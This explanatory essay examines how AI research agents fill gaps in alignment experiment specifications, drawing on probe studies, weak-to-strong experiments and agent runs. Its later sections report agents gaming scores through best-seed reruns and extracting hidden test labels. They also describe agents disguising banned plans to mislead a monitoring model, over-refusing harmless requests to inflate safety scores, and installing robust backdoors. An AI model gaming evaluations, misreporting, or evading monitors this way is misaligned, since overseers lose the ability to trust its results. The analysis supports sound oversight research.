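# How AI research assistants silently resolve underspecified choices in alignment experiments

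## What a research specification leaves open

A research agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and reports results over many steps with little human input. Scientists in several fields now give such agents work they used to do themselves. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have also begun to delegate experiments to agents.

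The agent works from a specification, the written description of the experiment. A specification always leaves some settings, comparison methods, data filters and scoring rules open, and the agent usually picks them while it writes the code. An underspecified choice is a decision that the experiment needs but the specification does not settle. Silent resolution happens when the agent makes such a choice without telling the person who will rely on the result. Many of these choices do not matter, but some determine whether the experiment supports its conclusion, and someone who sees only the final report cannot tell that there was a choice to make.

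### From specification to report

Gunsilius and colleagues describe the process for a researcher who wants to know how a minimum wage affects employment. The researcher puts the data in a folder, states the question and outlines a design. The agent inspects the data, writes code, runs preliminary analyses, revises them and settles on one estimate to report. Instructions differ a great deal in precision: a researcher may name the estimator and attach files on the structure of the data, or may simply ask for something interesting. In symbols,

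Q = A_r(D, Ξ),

where Q is the analysis that the agent finally reports, r the prompt and its accompanying files, D the data, and Ξ the randomness in the model's output and its tools. Even with r fixed, the analysis can change with the data and with chance. A fuller r narrows the range of Q but seldom reduces it to a single point.

In a machine-learning experiment, the agent has to decide which data to keep, which model to study and which hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) to use. It needs a baseline, which is a simpler or older method to compare the new one with, and a way of scoring both. It also has to decide how often to repeat the run and when to stop, which is easy to overlook. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) includes a written rule that the agent stops when its budget runs out or after about 15 experiments without improvement. Without such a rule, an agent may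 stop as soon as a result looks favourable, and the reported figure then depends on when it stopped.

Experienced researchers leave gaps too, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) counted some of them in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 experts to describe experiments to a coding agent, which implemented and ran them. A second language model first read every description and rejected it if the coding agent would have had to make research decisions or important assumptions of its own. The experts proposed an average of 48.75 experiments per run and had 5.62 rejected, about one in nine. Three quarters of the rejections were for underspecification. The experts improved with practice, and rejections per proposal were 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Because they could learn from the reason given for each rejection and resubmit, a specification that nobody screens probably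 has more gaps.

Jaffe and Sherburn also print a description that passed. It covers the simplest experiment in its task, training a language model on unfiltered text in nine languages. Even for this experiment, with the training script already fixed, the description gives each language's share of the text, the order in which to take documents, what to do when a language runs out of documents, the random seed for shuffling, the logging interval and the figures to report.

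### A one-sentence specification

A busy researcher might type, "Train a linear probe on a model's activations to detect deceptive answers, and show that it beats asking the model directly."

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. These numbers are the activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. In the standard form, as Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define it, it is a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. For an activation vector h it computes

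p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the answer is deceptive. Training finds the weights w and the offset b from examples with the labels "honest" and "deceptive". The baseline in the request, asking the model directly, means following the answer with a question such as "Did you lie?"

At least eight choices remain open, and the table gives three defensible options for each. Among the metrics, AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly drawn honest one, so 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive answers caught and the share of honest answers passed.

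| Choice | Three defensible options |
|---|---|
| Layer | 40%, 50% or 60% of the way through the model |
| Token position | last token of the answer; mean over the answer; mean over all but its last five tokens |
| Training examples | facts stated under honest and deceptive instructions; lies told under pressure; lies told in a role |
| Regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | weak; medium; strong |
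| Prompt for the baseline | "Did you lie?"; "Was that answer truthful?"; "Were you being honest?" |
| Metric | AUROC; balanced accuracy; share of lies caught |
| Threshold above which an answer counts as deceptive | 0.5; the value that flags 1% of honest answers; the best value on validation data |
| Seeds (starting points for the random numbers) | one run; mean of three; mean of ten |

Eight choices with three options each give 3⁸ = 6,561 experiments, though a few are duplicates because AUROC needs no threshold. The baseline prompt, the metric and the threshold can be changed without retraining the probe, so there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to train it and 27 ways to compare each trained probe with the baseline. The request also leaves open the model and the stopping rule. Three options for each of those would bring the total to 59,049 experiments, of which the agent will normally report one.

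### Gap-filling, departure and disclosure

If the agent trains the probe on layer 20, it has filled a gap, because the specification doesn't include a layer. If it finds the linear probe weak and trains a small neural network instead, it has departed from the specification, which requires a linear probe, even if the network is the better detector. Whether the agent discloses its choice is a separate question in both cases. An agent that writes "layer 20, the best of three on validation data" in its report has disclosed the gap it filled. If it doesn't mention the neural network, readers will assume the result came from a linear probe.

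It is not always clear whether a choice follows the specification. If the specification says to ask the model directly about its honesty, asking it to rate its honesty from 0 to 10 arguably still counts, but giving the transcript to a different model does not.

A reviewer can find a departure from the specification by comparing it with the code line by line, but a filled gap has no corresponding line in the specification, so the reviewer must already know what a complete specification would have contained. A diff report, which lists every point at which the experiment as run adds to or differs from the specification, would cover both. *TasteVal* also has separate rules for the two. Its coding agent may not change a hyperparameter, model size or data budget that the researcher specified, and it may not fill in "significant gaps". In either case it must mark the experiment as failed and report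 the reason. The agent must still judge which gaps are significant.

### Harmless and outcome-critical choices

A choice is outcome-critical if its reasonable alternatives would lead to different conclusions. In the probe example the conclusion depends on the sign of

Δ = (score of the probe) − (score of asking directly).

A choice that moves one of the scores by two points is harmless when the margin Δ is twenty points, but it may change the outcome when Δ is half a point. Researchers therefore need some idea of Δ to list in advance which choices could change the outcome.

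An instruction to compare a probe with "asking the model directly" leaves open what counts as the model's answer, and that choice can decide which method looks better. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested detectors on eight models that had a hidden goal and were trained to deny it. Their most elaborate probe, a small transformer, reached a median AUROC of 90.8%, slightly below the 91.3% reached by the model's own self-report. They measured self-report by asking a follow-up question, such as whether the model had responded truthfully, and comparing the probabilities it assigned to an admitting and a denying reply. An agent could instead have taken the original denial as the model's answer. Because every transcript in the test was a denial, some true and some false, that baseline would have scored at chance and the probe would have looked far better.

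*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports a similar near-tie in Chinese models that give false answers on politically sensitive topics. Prompting such a model to classify its own answers worked nearly as well as using an uncensored model, and linear probes reached similar accuracy with less compute. Whether the probe beats prompting then depends on whether compute counts, which the specification also leaves open.

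The choice of training examples has the largest measured effect on the probe's own score. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained probes to distinguish the two. They built 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each setting explained. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On a second, larger model, the instructions explained 71.0%. On one test set, the default instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance, while instructions about lying under pressure gave 0.697. The choice that matters most is therefore what "deceptive" means, even though the word doesn't look like a technical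 setting in the request.

The small percentages need careful reading because Natarajan and colleagues tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found probe accuracy near 50% in early layers and highest in the middle ones, so the choice of layer is minor only within a suitable range. Token choice can also matter more than their results suggest. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of related detectors, averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one cut mean AUROC from 0.952 to 0.853, while averaging over the response alone lowered it by only 0.020. Natarajan and colleagues never averaged over the whole conversation, which may explain why token choice hardly mattered in their results. Some choices do look harmless. In the same audit, replacing the mean with more robust estimators when building the detector changed results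 by at most 0.0007.

A choice that makes little difference on average can still matter for the one model an agent uses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained probes on models' yes-or-no replies to a follow-up question and tested three wordings. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "did you lie" and 0.79 for each of the alternatives. On DeepSeek-V3.2, however, balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73 when the question was about honesty.

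The choice of metric alone can determine whether a probe appears to work. Cooney and colleagues ran an older type of probe on models they had trained to lie, and its median balanced accuracy was 0.52, close to chance. Its AUROC was 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies above honest answers, but the threshold, which came from ordinary conversations, no longer separated them. An agent would therefore describe the probe as moderately useful if it reported only AUROC, and as useless if it reported only balanced accuracy.

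### Human precedents

This problem predates AI agents. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data, usually called researcher degrees of freedom, raises the false-positive rate far above the nominal 5%. If a researcher tries k independent analyses of data with no real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 34% for eight analyses and 64% for twenty. Analyses of the same dataset overlap, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it remains. The paper proposed disclosure as the remedy, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers.

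Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, added that the problem arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis and does not intend to fish for a result, if the details of the analysis depend on the data. In the probe example, an agent might notice that the probe flags harmless fiction as deceptive and remove fiction from the test set. The filter is defensible, but the agent would have had no reason to think of it if the probe had scored well on fiction, so the final score is no longer a fair test.

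When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four frontier agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time. The probe request has a related flaw, because "show that it beats" states the desired result in advance.

Experiments on language models involve choices that psychologists never had to make, such as the model version, the prompt and the rule for discarding malformed answers. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one such experiment to test whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number seen beforehand. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the version. Vaccaro points out that running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas recruiting more human participants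 is slow and expensive, so time and money no longer keep researchers from trying many versions.

In alignment research, a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by following the released code, which apparently differed from the paper in how it set the threshold. According to the paper, the probe's scores are averaged over each answer, and the threshold is the value that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and used their 99th percentile. With the threshold set as the paper describes, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This would be an undisclosed departure in the terms used above, and it is easy to miss because both procedures can be described as "calibrated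 to 1%".

Researchers who try to replicate AI safety papers tell similar stories in online discussions. In one, a well-received result held only under a very specific evaluation set-up. They usually don't name the papers. These accounts are evidence that many researchers worry about the problem, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

### Evidence on agents

No published study appears to have removed details from an alignment specification and measured what agents do with the rest. The nearest experiments come from other fields. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) strips preferences, technical names and scope limits from questions to deep research agents, which search for sources and write an answer. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares complete tasks with versions in which the goal, context or constraints are missing or ambiguous. Gaps in the goal left the most work unfinished,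 and agents used more tokens on average with every kind of gap than on the complete tasks.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) covers 69 families of tasks in DevOps, the running of software systems, and varies the clarity of the instruction while keeping the environment and the correct safe action the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the instruction was ambiguous about the target. Such mistakes can be detected afterwards because the correct target is known, whereas training a probe at a different layer, or against a weaker baseline, only produces another plausible number. The evidence for alignment therefore has to come from runs in which people examined what agents did on real alignment problems, and from controlled studies in machine learning, data science and social science. AI analysts in those studies have also reached different conclusions from the same data and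 question.

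## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two large experiments in 2026 in which research agents worked on alignment problems. It calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). In both experiments, people chose in advance how to score the results and left most other decisions to the agents.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

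In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The small model stands in for human supervisors, and the larger one for a future system more capable than they are. The aim is for the larger model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels.

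Burns and colleagues introduced the usual measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula in words:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

Each term is a model's performance on test data, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%. The student has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, a PGR of 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Noise matters more when the gap is small. One point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when it is 5 points.

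In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each in its own isolated environment, and shared findings and code through a forum and a common store. Wen and colleagues kept the correct labels out of these environments. Each agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

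The agents reached a best PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, which cost about $18,000. Two of the human authors had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. With the accuracies in the example above, a PGR of 0.97 would correspond to 79.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for a PGR of 0.23.

### What the task left open

The agents all had the same goal, a higher PGR on the chat task, but each had a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, gives the examples of one agent that started from interpretability tools and another that started from reweighting the training data. The agents chose the method, its hyperparameters and the number of seeds, and could request a score from the server as often as they liked.

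Much of what they did with this freedom was to fill in ordinary details that the task left open. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, trained the student from 16 different seeds and averaged the predictions after trimming the most extreme 15% at each end. The task didn't call for 16 seeds or that trimming rule, but both are part of the method, so anyone who repeats it will average in the same way.

Agents also used seeds in a way that doesn't carry over to a repeat run. In the extreme case that Wen and colleagues describe, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best test-set score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. A held-out evaluation uses data kept away from whoever develops the method. Here the agents never saw the test labels, but they could see test scores for as many attempts as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially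 our test set is a validation set".

They list this under reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score should measure. But their published description has no rule against it and explicitly allows unlimited scoring. Going by the task's wording, the agents filled a gap. The agents also ignored a convention that any machine-learning researcher would know against choosing a model by its test score and then reporting that score as its performance.

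In the maths and coding tasks, the models judged whether a solution was correct, and the data contained shortcuts. Agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a maths problem was usually right, so the student didn't need the teacher. On the coding task, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Using these patterns raises PGR, as the agents were instructed to do, but it doesn't show how a weak supervisor can teach a strong student. Wen and colleagues had prepared a second test set for each task, with maths problems from another source and harder coding problems from the original source. The methods that relied on these patterns did well there too, so they would have passed the standard check for overfitting.

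Two other behaviours are harder to defend as interpretations of the task. Some agents wrote and ran tests on the code that the student was supposed to judge, which removes both the teacher and the student from the experiment. Others used the server's scores to recover some of the correct test labels. The researchers had deliberately removed those labels, so recovering them broke an obvious rule, whether or not it was written down.

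None of the authors had predicted any of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around it. Limiting scoring requests helped only when the limit was very tight, at around ten requests over hundreds of hours. With any more practical limit, the agents rationed their requests and the same behaviour came back.

Anthropic writes in the shorter account that the team detected and disqualified such entries. It gives the most-frequent-answer shortcut and the code tests as examples but does not mention seed selection. Neither account gives the number of seeds or scoring requests behind the 0.97. Wen and colleagues also do not say whether the agents were open about these tactics in their forum posts, so the April experiment is good evidence of how agents resolve open choices, but not of how often they do so silently.

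### What keeping the best seed adds

Suppose that a method's score varies from seed to seed around a mean m, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An agent that runs n seeds and keeps the best should expect a score of

m + c(n)·σ, with c(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor c(n) is 0.56 for two seeds, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If a method has a mean PGR of 0.50 and σ is 0.05, the best of ten runs will score about 0.58 on average, although the method hasn't changed.

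Some of that excess is real for the one model the agent kept. Scores differ between seeds partly because some trained models are better than others and partly because some happen to suit the particular test questions. If the standard deviations from these two sources are 0.04 and 0.03, they combine to 0.05. Differences in model quality then account for 64% (0.04² divided by 0.05²) of the expected excess of 0.077, or 0.049, and the other 0.028 disappears on fresh questions. But the agents were looking for a training method, and anyone who retrains with a new seed loses the whole 0.077 on average.

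A single round of seed selection cannot explain the April result. The agents beat the human baseline by 0.74, and σ would have to be about 0.48 for the best of ten seeds to produce that lead. The effect of repeated rounds is harder to bound, since each generation learns from a model selected in the previous round. Seed selection could easily determine the ranking among the agents' own methods, though. Two of the methods Wen and colleagues present scored 0.78 and 0.75, and a few extra seeds can add more than that 0.03 difference.

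### Seven days against 800 hours

Much less work went into the human baseline. Wen and colleagues do not report the actual hours, but two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. Even working around the clock, they would have reached only 336 hours.

The agents and the human researchers also had different jobs. The human researchers tuned four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting answers from the strong model without labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher. The agents started with code for these baselines, could change, combine or abandon them, and read each other's findings. So the 0.97 came from an open-ended search, while the 0.23 came from tuning four fixed methods. A comparison of agents with people would need to give both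 the same brief and the same number of scoring requests.

More tuning might not have helped the baselines much. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested modified loss functions and probe-based methods for weak-to-strong training, using Qwen1.5 0.5B (from the same family as the April teacher) and Llama 3 8B. The results were generally negative, and only one added loss term showed possible signs of a consistent gain. This evidence is indirect because the student and datasets were different, but it suggests that the agents' lead did not come simply from longer tuning of known methods. All five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored at least 0.62.

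### Transfer to new data and to a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task to maths and coding, allowing new hyperparameters but no changes to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on coding, where the strong model's untrained predictions, which it depended on, were much poorer.

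The 0.94 figure is the best evidence that the leading method's success did not come only from repeated scoring. The agents had developed the method on other data, so it could not have benefited from chat-task seeds or the maths shortcut. The new hyperparameters may still have raised the figure somewhat, since choosing them is another round of selection.

A trial on Anthropic's own training infrastructure was less successful. The team applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which replies people found helpful. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method the team used. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective one, whereas Wen and colleagues say it was a method that estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task.

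The method requires measuring which reply the untrained model prefers. In the production trial, the team asked the model to choose between A and B in a single token, and the resulting preferences were too weak to correct any labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that letting the model reason first, or scoring whole replies, might have worked better. If they are right, the negative result also depended on how the team measured preference, which the method does not specify.

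### The case for loose direction

Wen and colleagues tried specifying more of the agents' work and advise against it. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing ideas and writing a plan to a small test, full training and analysis, than when they had no prescribed workflow. Agents following the sequence rushed into full training on untested assumptions, while those without it first ran experiments that needed little compute. Agents given a list of specific ideas, which Claude had generated in advance, also did much worse than agents given a vague direction. Agents with no direction at all soon converged on a few approaches such as self-training, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

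The findings on workflows and ready-made ideas come from development logs, and Wen and colleagues note that they did not validate them at full scale. The comparison also treats a higher PGR as better, but an agent with more freedom can raise PGR by finding either a better method or another way to exploit the scoring, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

They also argue that researchers usually publish what worked, while the agents' logs keep every failed idea and abandoned hyperparameter by default. A reader could use these logs to count the seeds behind a winning score. This is an advantage over most human research, but only for someone who goes through the logs of 800 agent-hours.

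### The August study

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) moved to ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief instead of telling the truth). For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train the failure out of a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

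This time the researchers settled far more in advance. For each failure they picked three to five benchmarks to optimise and another that the agents never saw. On each benchmark b they measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents' objective was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Fractions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.49, but 0.6, 0.5 and 0 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 0.37. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, which made it harder to infer individual test answers from the scores. A separate check rejected models that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

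Before training, an agent also had to write a short paper, without results, describing the objective, data and training settings. One monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data and for help from larger models. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run. Approval applied only to that exact code. This review covers undisclosed settings and undisclosed changes of plan, the two kinds of silent choice inside a method. It cannot cover what happens afterwards, such as how many times the agent runs the approved method.

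For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the untrained model in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one model plays an adversarial user over several turns and a judge grades the transcript. Chen and colleagues used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods but selected nothing on Petri, so Petri is the more independent test. In a later trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score in that trial, so the 65% is not an independent result.

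The results depended heavily on the human researchers' choices. When a team of agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes), its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method widened the gap by 11.9% on one related benchmark and closed only 2.0% of it on another. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model safer in ten respects at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 but was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests, and the best acceptable one scored only 21.61. Excessive refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections. The goal of making a model safer does not rule out making it refuse more, and the agents did this until a check that the researchers had set up beforehand stopped them.

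The capability check could reliably detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues state that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not certify that capability is unchanged. They first wrote, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that the methods preserve general capability, but changed this to "largely preserves" in the later version.

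The comparison with people was again uneven. Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. The team trained each idea with three seeds and scored it, but the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and saw a score for every benchmark after each one. The geometric mean makes this difference matter more, because a single weak benchmark ruins the overall score of an otherwise good idea, and only the agents could repair it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. One human proposal on deception describes its training settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody with access to the scores tuned them.

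Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they point out that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. For 150 equally good methods, the factor c(n) would be about 2.6. The size of the agents' lead also depends on how the results are summarized. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

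### The 2.4% and the rules behind it

Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. They report the same figure for trajectories, the full records of what an agent did and thought, because every method came from a fresh session. The figure is therefore a share of attempts and doesn't show what share of agents cheated at least once. It seems to exclude the side experiments, since three extra teams working on jailbreaks proposed 1,188 methods between them.

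A monitoring model scored each section of a trajectory for suspicion, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged ones in full. Failed attempts to cheat also counted. The method works best when agents write down what they intend. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, on the grounds that the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning, but says this may not hold for future models.

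In 26 of the 39 cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The monitor's instructions list "reporting the best of many seeds or evaluation runs" as cheating. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the agents' own briefing had four hard rules: no access to benchmark data, no training data from a larger model, one submission per iteration, and no exceeding the compute budget. An agent that resubmits an unchanged method once per iteration breaks none of them. The full briefing may have been more explicit, but going by the published summary, agents exploited a gap in their instructions in two thirds of the recorded cheating cases, using a tactic already seen in April.

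The remaining cases are clearer because the agents knew of a rule, set out to break it and tried to conceal that they had. In ten, the training data imitated the format of a benchmark, and the agent planned how to get it past the monitor. In eight, some of which overlap with the others, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan as something generic. None of these agents' methods reached the top three on a leaderboard. A lucky re-run did once, but Chen and colleagues reported a different method.

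### Convergence on published techniques

The August briefing let agents use any form of training and any permitted data. Yet Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the proposals for sycophancy relied on the same published idea, training the model on those of its own answers that do not give in to the user. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With the choice left to them, nearly all the agents used the dominant method in the literature.

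That choice had a large effect on the score. In separate sycophancy runs, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The best method then closed 4.5% or 6.0% of the gap, depending on the permitted data, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. Allowing one form of self-distillation, which keeps the trained model's output close to that of a frozen copy, raised the figure from 4.5% to 18.7%. Each condition was run only once, but the differences are large. The popular technique worked well on the benchmarks, though it was perhaps not the best available. When the researchers accepted only proposals that a judge model found surprising, the agents beat the unrestricted sycophancy run on the benchmarks but did worse on Petri. On power seeking, they matched the unrestricted run on the benchmarks and did much better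 on Petri.

The five agents in a team shared the same underlying model, literature survey and leaderboard, so their agreement on a method does not count as five independent judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared weights and training can also make agents' errors correlated.

Different starting points did not prevent the convergence. In the jailbreak experiments, Chen and colleagues gave each agent in some five-agent teams a different human idea. They measured the variety of each team's methods by entropy, which is 3 bits when all eight families of methods are equally common. These teams began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams whose agents all shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs every type of team was near 0.4 bits.

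## Three alignment runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, described three runs of its own research agents. The set-up resembled Anthropic's, with several Claude agents working in parallel and a score for every submission. But Arcadia's researchers wanted to know what each agent was pursuing at different points in a run, and whether the person supervising it would notice.

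Each run used four to six agents and typically lasted about 16 hours. The agents submitted pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), each containing a hypothesis and a result. A held-out evaluation scored every submission, and a leaderboard displayed the scores. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, and agents could read one another's. As in Anthropic's April experiment, the agents saw their scores but not the evaluation data.

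The team has tried judging runs by final scores, surveys of researchers and transcript analysis. It now finds check-ins most useful. A check-in copies an agent's conversation partway through a run, then asks the copy to describe its current goal in its own words and to say whether it would behave differently without a competition, a leaderboard or a single winner. A judge model then scores how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match the researcher's intent, from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended outcome). Researchers can also run check-ins afterwards on saved conversations.

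### Synthetic concepts

In the first run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of arbitrary associations, such as red, dog and triangle. A model that has learned a bundle should supply the missing items when shown only some of them. The score was accuracy on held-out data, provided the model stayed above a minimum level of coherence. The supervising researcher, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and submitted valuable work. The best score also rose in steady steps.

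The check-ins complicated this account. One agent stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another called the public metric uninformative and began to optimise the held-out score directly. A third decided that differences among its best configurations were mostly noise, and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. It explained that the final ranking would use its highest score, so each submission was another chance to raise it, and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

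Arcadia's account mentions no limit on how often an agent could score near-duplicates of the same method, so the third agent seems to have filled a gap rather than broken a rule. The task also didn't specify what the score was for. The researcher wanted an estimate of how well a method worked, while the agent treated a high score as the goal. The researcher had seen no reason to ask the agent about this, though it answered frankly when asked.

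The rising best score should not have reassured anyone much. If 200 submissions all used the same method and differed only by chance, the expected number of record scores, counting the first, would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200 ≈ 5.9.

The plot would still climb in steps, although the method had not improved. Arcadia's researchers say the gaming did not spoil the run as a whole, which is plausible because it involved only a dozen of a couple of hundred submissions. The gain from such gaming depends on the amount of data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUROC by 0.016 on average, but the effect nearly vanished in datasets of 5,000 examples.

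These near-duplicates appeared in the record, but private seed selection leaves only one submission on the leaderboard. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists this practice among the exploits of Anthropic's agents.

A scoring rule can define in advance what counts as an improvement. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system for teams of research agents, estimates the standard deviation σ between runs of identical code. It accepts a gain of more than 2σ directly, and a smaller one only if a rerun with a second seed confirms it. This makes resubmitting an unchanged method less likely to succeed, but it can still succeed by chance. If the current best score equals a method's true average and the noise is normal, a rerun of that method has a 2.3% chance of beating it by more than 2σ. The chance that at least one of ten reruns does so is 21%.

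### A backdoor task with a saturated metric

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the second run, the agents had to install a backdoor without damaging the model's general capabilities, and the backdoor had to survive random fine-tuning. The evaluation applied the same fine-tuning attack to every submitted model, then tested whether the backdoor still worked and whether the model had kept its general capabilities.

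The metric reached its ceiling immediately, which the researchers had not intended. The agents then built harder metrics of their own, including stronger attacks, and used them to improve their methods. They eventually found a way to install backdoors that random fine-tuning does not remove. Arcadia's researchers call this by far the most successful of the three runs. They think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because the score could not go any higher.

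The specification set the metric, but the specified attack was too weak to show which backdoors were robust, so the agents had to decide how strong an attack a robust backdoor should withstand. They could do this without lowering their leaderboard scores, so the run doesn't show that agents would replace a bad metric if that did lower their scores.

Two runs in *AutoMark* (2026), where agents devised watermarks (statistical marks hidden in generated text), support the idea that agents explore more when they cannot keep submitting to raise their score. In one run, the first agent had eleven submissions and spent ten of them in about four hours on one scheme and its variants. With one submission left, the next eight agents built and tested 15 new schemes locally before submitting another. In the other run, an agent with four submissions spent them all on one scheme, whereas twelve later agents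 with one submission each produced twelve different schemes. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, kept gaming the score under any practical limit on submissions, so limiting submissions may encourage exploration without removing the incentive to cheat.

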